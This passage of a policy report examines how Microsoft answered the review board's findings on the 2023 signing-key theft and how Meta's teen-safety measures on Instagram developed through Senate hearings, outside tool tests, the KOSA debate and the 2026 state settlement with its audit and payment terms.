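The most persuasive part of the review is its comparison of Microsoft with other cloud companies. Microsoft's main competitors redesigned their sign-in systems after a 2009 attack on Google and other firms, which Google's researchers tied to the same hackers. Google, for example, began recording most of the tokens it issued, so that a forged one would have no matching record. These changes make it hard to argue that no company could have stopped a government's hackers.

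The board also criticized what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company wrote in a blog post that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that records what a program was doing when it failed. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence that a crash dump had contained the key, and it told the board so in November. It corrected the post in March 2024, after the board had asked about it several times. Of Microsoft's changes, this correction is probably the one the review influenced most, since the company had left the error in place for six months.

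Sixteen of the board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft. The board wanted the company to publish a reform plan with dates and consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It urged all cloud companies to replace keys often and automatically, store them in isolated systems and give customers security logs at no extra charge.

Another recommendation was that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, verify every year which of these practices the major cloud companies had adopted, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer. This would have created a lasting outside check, but CISA does not appear to have published such a review.

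### What Smith promised

In his written testimony for the hearing on June 13, Smith (2024), in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, "without equivocation or hesitation". In person he also deflected some of the criticism, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). He made several specific promises:

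- Microsoft would act on all 16 recommendations and on 18 further objectives of its own.
- From July 2024, a third of the individual performance element of each top executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. An outside party would give the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a committee of directors an independent assessment of progress.
- Every employee's performance review would cover security.
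- The company would brief CISA in detail and keep the House committee "fully informed" about its progress.

The promise about pay covered only a third of one part of the bonus, and most of these executives' pay comes in stock. For the year that ended in June 2024, the directors cut Nadella's cash bonus roughly in half, to $5.2 million, at his request. His total pay still rose 63%, to about $79 million.

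Microsoft's reforms began before the hearing. The company launched its main program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. It expanded the program after a breach of its corporate email by Russian government hackers, disclosed in January 2024, and again after the board's report. In May, it announced that it would tie executives' pay to security. But Microsoft's directors settled the details of the pay plan the day before Smith testified, so the hearing probably served as a deadline. The hearing also put the company's promises on the congressional record.

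### What the progress reports count

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) covers six areas of engineering: protecting passwords and keys, isolating systems from one another, securing networks, securing programmers' tools, detecting attacks, and fixing flaws faster. Microsoft has published four progress updates under the title *Securing our future*, in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The table also uses the counts of objectives in Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). A dash means Microsoft's summary has no figure.

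| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, as full-time equivalents | 34,000 | 34,000 for 11 months | 35,000 | – |
| Objectives | – | 5 of 28 nearly complete, 11 with significant progress | 5 of 28 nearly complete, 12 with significant progress | 3 at target, 3 nearly complete, 12 with significant progress |
| Sign-in that resists phishing | Enforced in production systems | 92% of employee accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
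| Microsoft app tokens checked by standard code | More than 73% | 90% | – | – |
| New ways of detecting attacks | – | More than 200 | More than 50 | More than 100, for a total above 350 |
| Unused apps removed | 730,000 | – | – | 1.4 million |

The engineer count measures only effort. The other rows are more useful because they describe defenses that now exist or weaknesses that Microsoft has removed. The token figure is directly relevant to the 2023 theft because inconsistent token checking let attackers use a consumer key to open government mailboxes. In September 2024 Microsoft also reported that it had automated the replacement of signing keys for consumer and business accounts and moved the keys into dedicated security hardware.

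High percentages can still hide a dangerous gap. The Russian hackers needed only one account to get in, an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. Microsoft's removal of 6.3 million old or unused tenants (separate customer-style environments within its cloud) by April 2025 may therefore have done as much good as the improvement in employees' sign-in.

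None of the summaries includes a count of breaches or evidence that they have become rarer. The nearest thing to a result is Microsoft's statement in April 2025 that it was fixing 73% of cloud vulnerabilities within a new, shorter time limit. CIO Dive pointed out that Microsoft had not said what the limit was.

The summaries also don't report how often Microsoft discovers an intrusion before a customer does, which it failed to do in 2023. That would be more informative than a count of breaches, which can rise simply because detection improves. The summaries track Microsoft's own objectives and don't go through the board's 16 recommendations one at a time.

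Microsoft says the figures go through "serious validation and verification" before it publishes them. Outsiders mostly have to trust this claim, and Smith did not promise to publish the independent assessment that goes to Nadella and the directors.

### SharePoint and the engineers in China

In July 2025, about 20 months after the initiative began, hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had released fixes on July 8, but attackers found ways around them, and the company had to issue emergency updates later that month. It attributed attacks to three groups based in China. The attacks had hundreds of victims, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Some attackers stole cryptographic keys from the servers, which could let them back in even after a customer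 had installed the update.

The progress reports mostly describe Microsoft's own cloud and staff, so the attacks don't contradict them. The attacks did not affect SharePoint's cloud version, and the flaws may have been in the older software for years. But Smith had told Congress that Microsoft would make its fixes more comprehensive and timely, and the first SharePoint fixes were incomplete.

The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances carried out the engineers' instructions, but they often lacked the skill to tell whether an instruction was harmful. ProPublica did not identify a theft of data through this arrangement. Within days Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China for that work.

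This arrangement had continued throughout the board's review, Smith's testimony and the first year and a half of the Secure Future Initiative. The board had been asked to examine sign-in systems, so it had little reason to look at who provided technical support, but Microsoft did, because it was supposed to be reassessing its security as a whole after an attack by Chinese hackers. A news story changed the practice faster than any of the formal oversight had.

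### The Passport order

Microsoft had made similar promises two decades earlier. Its Passport service let people sign in to many websites with one account. After a complaint by EPIC and other consumer groups, the FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated the service's security. The company settled in August 2002.

InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC* reported that Microsoft paid no fine and agreed to independent audits every two years for 20 years. Later violations could cost $11,000 each per day. Smith, already the company's top lawyer, said Microsoft would "work to meet and exceed that bar", according to CRN's *Microsoft Ordered To Boost Passport Security, Privacy*. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002), the outside assessor had to certify that the security program gave "reasonable assurance" of protection. PwC later used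 the same standard when it approved Facebook's privacy program.

The order became final on December 20, 2002. A letter from the FTC (2004) shows that within 15 months its staff had investigated possible violations, but the agency never publicly penalized Microsoft under the order. The order expired in December 2022, about five months before the hackers began reading officials' email.

Passport eventually became the Microsoft account, the consumer sign-in system whose key the hackers stole. Microsoft created that key in 2016 and stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, both while the order was in force. The order probably covered the renamed service, in which case its assessors either missed the neglected keys or failed to get them replaced. Extending the order by a few months would probably not have prevented the theft.

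Microsoft's internal campaign from the same year also faded. In a January 2002 memo, its founder, Bill Gates, told all employees to choose security over new features. Nadella gave nearly the same instruction in 2024. The board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* noted that the earlier campaign forced Microsoft to halt development of its core software, but the new one did not. The 2002 campaign is the closest available precedent for the Secure Future Initiative, and it suggests that a change in priorities at Microsoft can wear off even after a more drastic start.

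### Who is left to check

The changes to signing keys seem the most likely to last. Software now replaces the keys automatically, so the change, like YouTube's label for children's videos, doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. The bonus formula and senior executives' attention are easier to lose, since the directors can revise the formula in any year and Nadella's successor may care more about something else.

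Outside supervision has declined. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the review board, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Mark Green, the Republican who had chaired the Microsoft hearing, defended the new administration's right to decide the board's future.

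The following month, a senior department official said the department would re-form the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, still described the board's future as unsettled that September. The board had reviewed individual incidents and had no standing duty to review Microsoft again, but the possibility of a second investigation had presumably given the company some reason to keep its promises.

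CISA, which was supposed to do the yearly checks, has lost about 1,000 workers, nearly a third of its staff, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee in 2024, is due to become its chairman in January 2027 and could ask for the updates Smith promised. After the election, Thompson listed his priorities as rebuilding CISA, helping state and local governments and other poorly funded defenders, and making AI secure, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

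Customers can do some of the checks themselves. By the time the board reported, Microsoft had stopped reserving its detailed security logs for premium customers, so many more organizations can now set up an alert like the State Department's. Such an alert can reveal that someone is reading an organization's mail, but not whether Microsoft is protecting its keys.

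## Hearings on Instagram and teenagers, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2025, Senate committees repeatedly questioned Meta's executives and former employees about the harm Instagram does to teenagers. Senators relied on leaked documents and former employees because no neutral panel had investigated beforehand, as one had with Microsoft. Meta announced many of its new protections for teenagers shortly before an executive testified or a committee voted. Some of these protections have since disappeared. The main set of default protections was still in place in 2026, although outside testers found that much of it worked badly.

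### Instagram Kids and Haugen's testimony

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on Facebook's internal documents. Facebook's researchers had written in one slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems.

Facebook was then building a version of Instagram for children under 13, and in May 44 attorneys general had asked it to stop. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, paused the project on September 27. Facebook's head of safety testified to a Senate subcommittee three days later. On October 5, Frances Haugen, a former product manager and the source of the documents, told the same subcommittee that Facebook's leaders knew how to make their products safer but had put profits first.

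Meta has never released Instagram Kids. The pause has lasted longer than any other change in this case, perhaps because it takes no work to maintain. But it did not help the children already using ordinary Instagram under a false age, whom Mosseri had cited as his reason for building a separate app.

### Take a Break

On December 7, 2021, the day before Mosseri testified, Instagram launched Take a Break, which reminded people to stop scrolling after 10, 20 or 30 minutes. It was off by default, though Instagram said it would show teenagers notifications suggesting they turn it on.

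At that hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn said her staff had opened an account as a 15-year-old girl and found that it was public, although Instagram had announced in July that new accounts for under-16s would start private. Mosseri admitted that the company had missed accounts created on its website and promised to correct this. The fix was small, but it is one of the few changes to Instagram that can be traced so directly to a senator's question.

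Meta seems to have removed Instagram's Take a Break feature without announcing it. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (Fairplay, 2025) reports that testers received no prompt to turn it on in March, June or July 2025, and found no such option in the settings. Meta still publicly listed it among its safety tools. Teenagers now get a reminder after 60 minutes instead, which they can dismiss for the rest of the day.

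### Five chief executives and Teen Accounts

On January 31, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and Discord about the sexual exploitation of children. Mark Zuckerberg stood up and apologized to parents in the audience, some of whom held photographs of children who had died.

Meta had announced three changes in the preceding weeks. It put all teenagers on Instagram's strictest setting for sensitive content and began showing them late-night prompts to close the app. It also stopped under-16s from receiving messages from people they did not follow and were not connected to, unless a parent agreed to change the setting.

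Meta made a larger change on September 17, 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts. The next day, a House committee voted on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the main bill on the subject. Meta said it would move all users under 18 into these accounts automatically. The accounts are private, accept messages only from people the teenager follows or already knows on the app, and mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

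Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept these protections. Those users could not remove them alone, so the figure doesn't prove that they liked them. Optional tools had reached far fewer teenagers. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022.

| Change | Announced | What came next | On by default? | Last known status |
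|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of Instagram Kids | September 27, 2021 | Facebook's head of safety testified on September 30 | Does not apply | Never released |
| Take a Break | December 7, 2021 | Mosseri testified on December 8 | No | Apparently gone by 2025 |
| Strictest content setting for all teenagers | January 2024 | Five chief executives testified on January 31 | Yes | Part of Teen Accounts; testers still saw harmful posts |
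| Late-night reminders | January 2024 | The same hearing | Yes | Did not appear in 2025 tests |
| Limits on messages from strangers | January 2024 | The same hearing | Yes | Part of Teen Accounts; failed a test in March 2025 and apparently fixed by July |
| Teen Accounts | September 17, 2024 | A House committee voted on KOSA on September 18 | Yes | In place |

### Testing 47 safety tools

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive who testified to the Senate in November 2023, ran the first tests for the study in March 2025. Researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic group, worked with him on a second round in June and July. Fairplay and two groups founded by bereaved parents also took part in the project.

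The testers started from a list of 53 items on Meta's website. They left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test with their method. For the other 47 they proceeded as follows:

1. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or teenagers trying to make unwanted contact. The teenagers' accounts kept every default setting.
2. They wrote a scenario for each tool, such as an adult messaging a teenager who did not follow them, and worked out what the tool ought to do.
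3. They ran the scenarios on iPhones and recorded the screen. They tested the accounts when new and again after two weeks.
4. They rated each tool. Red meant that the tool was gone or that someone could get around it in less than three minutes. Yellow meant that it worked with serious limitations, and green that it worked as Meta had described.

They rated 30 tools red, 9 yellow and 8 green. Nine of the red tools never appeared during testing and seemed to have been discontinued. The last row of the table equals these totals minus the three categories above it.

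| What the tools were for | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Limiting sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Managing time on the app | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Checking ages and preventing sexualized content involving minors | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The most serious failure was that, in March, an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by the summer, but Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they did not know, and those adults could then message them.

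The content filters were also easy to bypass by accident. Instagram had blocked a hashtag that led to posts about eating disorders, but when a tester typed only part of it, the app suggested alternatives that led to similar posts. When the tester misspelled a search about self-harm, Meta's AI identified the intended topic, but the same screen still showed accounts devoted to self-harm. The supervising parents' accounts showed no sign that Instagram had recommended violent or self-harm content to the teenagers.

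Meta called the study "misleading, dangerously speculative", as TribLive reported, and said it misstated how the tools worked and how families used them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said teenagers placed in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, according to Varthabharati.

Stone could be right even if the test results are accurate. The testers acknowledged that they did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. They also rated strictly, giving at most a yellow rating to a tool that reduced harm without preventing it. A filter that a determined 15-year-old can bypass in two minutes may still protect one who isn't trying to. The testers counted each of Meta's announcements equally, so making accounts private by default had no more weight than a minor filter.

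The advocacy groups wanted Congress to pass KOSA, which gave them a reason to publicize failures. Cybersecurity for Democracy, however, does not endorse legislation. Daily Sabah quoted Laura Edelson, the Northeastern University professor who oversaw a review of the findings, as saying that many of the tools "simply are not working". Reuters reproduced some of the results in its own tests. Meta surveys its users about bad experiences and could settle much of the argument by publishing teenagers' responses from before and after the change.

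Most other tests have had similar results. In May 2025 two advocacy groups found that Instagram recommended sexual content to all of their test Teen Accounts. Time reported that another report critical of Meta's child safety tools came out within weeks of the Béjar study. The problem extends beyond Meta. According to MediaWell, a site run by the Social Science Research Council, researchers tested 86 child safety features on four platforms and found that 51 were broken, buried in settings or missing. On Snapchat, adults could find and message teenagers without restriction.

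### Did the hearings cause the changes?

The dates in the first table are too close together to be a coincidence. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, testified in September 2025 that the company neglected child safety until outside regulators investigated, then rushed out "features they know are inefficient and largely unused". Béjar, who worked with Instagram until 2021, described good ideas that managers had weakened until they no longer worked.

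But a company can't design, build and test a feature in the few days before a hearing. Instagram had publicly mentioned the idea of Take a Break in September 2021, before Haugen testified and more than two months before the launch. Mosseri's hearing probably determined the release date, and perhaps how quickly engineers finished the feature. The leaked research better explains why Instagram wanted it.

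According to a brief filed by plaintiffs suing Meta and made public in November 2025, the company's researchers recommended around 2019 that all teenagers' accounts be private by default. By 2020, Meta's growth team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it did this. Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021, but it did not extend the protection to nearly all teenagers until it introduced Teen Accounts. The brief gives the plaintiffs' side, but if it is accurate, Meta knew what to do and needed enough outside pressure to accept losing those users.

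The hearings supplied some of that pressure. But by September 2024, more than 40 states had sued Meta, the Senate had passed KOSA, and Britain and the European Union had new laws on online safety. The lawsuits and the prospect of a statute probably worried Meta more than further hearings did. The hearings may have mattered most by keeping the bill under consideration and giving parents a chance to speak publicly.

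Announcing a safety tool just before a hearing also gives an executive something to talk about, whether or not the tool works. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that Meta told the group it had held more than 40 events worldwide since 2024 to promote its teen safety tools. The company has put far less effort into publishing evidence of the tools' effects.

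### Documents, lawsuits and research that may have stopped

Haugen's documents also led states to act against Meta. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing reports about Meta's own research. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others filed separate cases. The lawsuits forced Meta to hand over many more internal records, and most of the states settled in 2026.

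The hearings also put internal documents and testimony on the public record, where other investigators could use them. This may have mattered more than any of the tools Meta announced around the same time. But the hearings' effect is hard to separate from that of the leak itself, because The Wall Street Journal had published the most damaging research before Haugen testified.

The leak may also have made Meta more reluctant to study harm. On September 9, 2025, Savage and another former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on children using its virtual reality headsets. They said that after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers began screening and sometimes blocking studies on sensitive subjects.

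One allegation concerned an interview with a family in April 2023. A teenage boy told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10, many times in virtual reality. Sattizahn and a second researcher said their boss had ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of the boy's claims. Meta said that if a company collects data from a child under 13 without a parent's consent, privacy rules require the company to delete it.

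Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the whistleblowers' evidence had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". In written answers after the hearing, Sattizahn (2025) responded that six current and former employees had given sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta also said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

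A count of approved studies doesn't show which questions the lawyers removed, and outsiders can't examine research that was never done. The accusation is plausible because Meta had a strong incentive to limit its research. Its researchers' findings had led to hearings and an investigation by the states, while a competitor that never studied the problem would have had nothing to leak. Meta had made a similar argument to the FTC about its privacy assessor. A rule requiring every large platform to measure and publish certain harms would weaken this incentive.

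### What Congress passed and what it did not

Congress has passed narrower laws on children's safety online. The REPORT Act of May 2024, which the Senate had approved before the five executives testified, requires platforms to report suspected child sex trafficking and online enticement of children. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither law regulates how Instagram designs its product for teenagers.

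Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022, the year after Haugen testified. It would require protective default settings for minors and a working system for reporting harm, according to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026). Its central provision is a "duty of care", which Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) describes as an obligation to take reasonable steps against harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety that result from design features like endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations.

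The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders would not bring it to a vote. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* explains the objection that a company facing large fines for failing to prevent loosely defined harms may delete anything risky, including useful information about healthy eating or being gay. What counts as reasonable could also change with each administration. Supporters reply that the duty covers design, and that without it companies can keep features their own research has linked to harm.

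This disagreement is hard to settle because a recommendation algorithm is both a design feature and a way of choosing what people read. A rule against endless scrolling barely affects speech, but a rule against recommending posts that worsen an eating disorder requires someone to decide which posts those are.

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 for its own package, the KIDS Act, which contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" on a list of dangers such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Negotiators had agreed to let states keep stricter laws. The House also agreed to hold platforms responsible for minors they ought to know about, as well as those they do know about. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights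 group critical of the bill, expects it to push platforms to collect more information about everyone's age.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version of KOSA by voice vote on August 5, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Blackburn, one of the bill's main sponsors, called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. When Meta settled with the states later that month, supporters of legislation argued that a law was still needed, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026). Lawmakers had not agreed on a compromise by October 9.

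On November 17 senators held another hearing on children's safety, about the gaming platform Roblox. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the senators hoped to use the annual defense bill to pass a different measure, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

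No full Senate vote on the 2026 version of KOSA had been reported by early December. If the bill does not become law before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. No federal statute requires Meta to keep Teen Accounts private or to leave the other default protections on.

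## The states' 2026 settlement with Meta

Since August 26, 2026, a federal court judgment has required Meta to keep teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in almost every state. The judgment also limits how long and how late teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook, and has an outside auditor check Meta's compliance for about five years. In the second week of a trial, Meta accepted these terms and agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing.

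### How the case reached a jury

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states' 2023 lawsuit mainly accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA, designing its apps in ways that drove excessive use by young people, and lying about the risks. As Fortune (2026) explained, the states targeted Meta's design choices and its own statements because a federal law, Section 230, has long protected platforms from liability for what users post.

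Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. After hearing arguments in April 2024, the court dismissed part of it but let much of the consumer protection case continue. In its ruling, published by FindLaw, the court held that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fit readily within the states' laws.

Juries had found against Meta in other cases before the states settled. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading users about safety, according to Leib's *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case* (2026). A later stage of that case, on what Meta had to do and pay to reduce the harm (abatement), led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion in August, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The case was separate from the privacy case that led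 to the $25 billion penalty in October. A Los Angeles jury also found against Meta in a private lawsuit. Thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue, and the states' settlement does not directly affect them.

The states' own trial, a test case for the rest, opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. They wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties as well as changes to the apps. The trial was due to run through October, but Meta settled after eight days, before Mark Zuckerberg testified.

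James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. He called it "proof that the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Steyer's group had campaigned for such changes, but the timing supports him. Years of Senate hearings had led Meta to adopt Teen Accounts, but it took eight days in front of a jury for the company to accept a time limit that teenagers cannot switch off themselves.

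### What changes on Instagram and Facebook

The new rules apply to "teen users". The judgment defines them as people with an actual or predicted age of 13 to 17, and Meta makes the predictions. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) and Meta's announcement describe the main settings and who can change them.

| Feature | Default for teenagers | Who can change it |
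|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours in total across Facebook and Instagram | Only a parent can lift the limit |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to direct messages | Only a parent can lift the block |
| Notifications in school hours | Muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., except for direct messages and security or safety alerts | A supervising parent |
| Like and reaction counts | Hidden | A supervising parent |
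| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup | Blocked | Apparently nobody |
| Personalized feed | On | The teenager can switch to a feed without personalization, and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager can turn it off, and a parent can require that |

The time limit counts scrolling on both apps together, including on any extra accounts that Meta detects. Teenagers will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Teenagers could dismiss Meta's earlier 60-minute reminder, so the prompts will probably matter much less than the limit.

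The settlement requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. This is much more specific than the FTC's requirement of a reasonable privacy program. But it measures response speed, and a fast reply that leaves a harmful post online would do little for the teenager who reported it.

Several other duties require Meta to keep protections it already had, including private accounts by default, restrictions on contact from suspicious adults, and its existing content settings. These protections made up much of Teen Accounts. Many of them did badly in tests, and Meta has now promised to maintain, review and improve them. The duty to maintain them is still useful because Meta would now risk a contempt case if it quietly dropped one, as it apparently did with Take a Break.

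The judgment also bans Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. The 2012 privacy order contained a similar ban, which the FTC later accused Facebook of breaking.

The biggest gap is that the personalized feed stays on by default. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center that studies technology policy, praised the default time limits but objected that keeping such feeds on "puts the burden back on young people and their parents". Few families had turned on Instagram's parental supervision, which supports his objection. Parents' tendency to leave settings alone should help the time limit and the night block, which also stay on by default. They could still fail if most parents agree the first time a teenager asks for more time.

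### How the audit works

The auditor's job differs in several ways from that of the assessors who approved Facebook's and Google's privacy programs in the 2010s. It works as follows:

1. Meta and the states choose the auditor together.
2. Meta gives the auditor access to its data and staff.
3. The auditor can take concerns to the attorneys general directly, without Meta's permission.
4. Every year the auditor tests whether Meta is complying and reports to the states.
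5. If the auditor finds a failure, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, within fixed deadlines.

Joint selection partly meets Megan Gray's proposal that the regulator choose the examiner. The duties are also specific enough for an auditor to test. An auditor can open an account as a 14-year-old to see whether it locks after two hours, and can count how many reports got a reply in time. PwC had no such specific standards for assessing Facebook's privacy program.

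The correction plans also make companies less likely to prefer lenient assessors, a problem that Meta's dispute with the FTC showed can arise when every reported gap is punished. Meta has less to lose from an honest finding if it has time to fix the problem before facing any serious consequence. But this also lets Meta fall short without serious consequences at first, so the plans' effect depends heavily on whether the states go to court when a failure recurs.

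Most of the audit material is confidential, so the public will see little of it. Outsiders can test the visible features, but they can't easily learn how many teenagers Meta has mistaken for adults, and those teenagers lose every other protection. The states will have to decide how much to reveal, and officials who celebrated the deal may be reluctant to say so if it is failing.

The audits last about five years, while most of the duties last ten. Meta (2026) disclosed that the time limit and the night block "will start with a five-year commitment", which becomes ten years only if its rivals join. If they don't, Meta could drop the two strongest protections at about the time the audits end. The remaining duties would run for another five years without yearly audits. Research on other companies suggests that violations can return after a monitor leaves.

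The settlement may also produce evidence that the public can use. Meta will share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. This is a real improvement because former employees have accused Meta of suppressing its own studies, although users who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. Meta also promised to evaluate regularly how often teenagers have harmful experiences. Publishing the results would help show whether the settlement is working, but Meta did not promise in its announcement to publish them.

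### What Google and TikTok have to do with it

News reports have put the settlement at both $17 billion and $18 billion, mainly because Texas made its own agreement. The judgment with the other states is worth up to $17.1 billion, while Meta's figure of about $18 billion includes the Texas agreement. According to Tech Policy Press, the $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica claims raised the other states' total from $16.68 billion to $17.1 billion.

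Meta must pay about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion regardless, in yearly installments over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on whether TikTok and Google's YouTube adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay $5.3 billion of their own. Half of Meta's $5.3 billion is tied to each rival's payment. The sums and the rules would change as follows:

| | If neither rival joins | If both join |
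|---|---|---|
| Meta pays | $12.7 billion | $18 billion |
| Google pays | Nothing under this deal | $5.3 billion |
| TikTok pays | Nothing under this deal | $5.3 billion |
| States receive in total | $12.7 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Daily limit on Meta's apps | Two hours in total | One hour for each app |
| Night block on Meta's apps | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |

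The states therefore stand to gain almost $16 billion if Google and TikTok both join, a third of it from Meta. This gives them a strong reason to sue if the two companies refuse. Pennsylvania's attorney general said after the settlement that the states would "not stand down" with other companies. Calvert, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, said the offer could be a way out of future litigation, and an expert quoted by Scientific American thought the two rivals had "every incentive to join in".

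That seems too confident. YouTube and TikTok may gain viewers when Instagram locks teenagers out at midnight, so they benefit from waiting. They might also win in court or settle for less. Google could easily pay $5.3 billion, but TikTok's American business would probably find it much harder to pay the same amount.

Meta would pay more and accept stricter rules if its rivals joined, yet it has publicly urged them to do so. It may think equal rules are worth the extra money and restrictions. The appeal also carries little risk for Meta if nobody expects the rivals to accept. Meta told investors it would record an expense of about $10 billion for the agreement, which is roughly what ten yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion are worth today. That expense does not appear to include the other $5.3 billion, so Meta does not seem to have expected to pay it.

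Meta is right that teenagers move easily between apps, and a limit on two of them may just send teenagers elsewhere. But linking the rules to rivals also lets Meta blame Google and TikTok if teenagers are no better off in 2030. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said on the day of the settlement that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". The stricter limit is also a smaller change than it sounds, since a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Meta's apps, one on each.

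### Is $17 billion too little?

The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, calculated that $17 billion over ten years comes to about ten days of Meta's profit each year. The guaranteed money alone comes to between seven and eight days. Fortune likened the cost to a 1% tax.

The group's figures imply a yearly profit of about $62 billion, so the whole guaranteed payment is about a fifth of one year's profit. The FTC's 2019 penalty was a similar share of Facebook's yearly profit, but Facebook did not have ten years to pay it.

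Part of the new payment may also reduce Meta's taxes. Companies normally can't deduct penalties paid to a government, but they can deduct money that counts as restitution or the cost of fixing the harm. The states must report at least half of Meta's payment in that category, according to PPC Land. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting half of the guaranteed amount would save Meta about $1.3 billion.

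The states reply that few settlements have been larger. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026), from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, ranked the Meta settlement among the largest state consumer protection settlements outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s. The $200 billion the four states sought was also never a realistic guide to what a court would award, as the judge's deep cut in New Mexico's privacy case later showed.

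The size of the settlement matters less for durability than whether future payments depend on Meta's behavior. Meta owes the same guaranteed installments whether it runs the night block well or badly. Once it has set that money aside, its only financial reason to comply is the threat of new penalties for violating the judgment.

### Age checks, released claims and free speech

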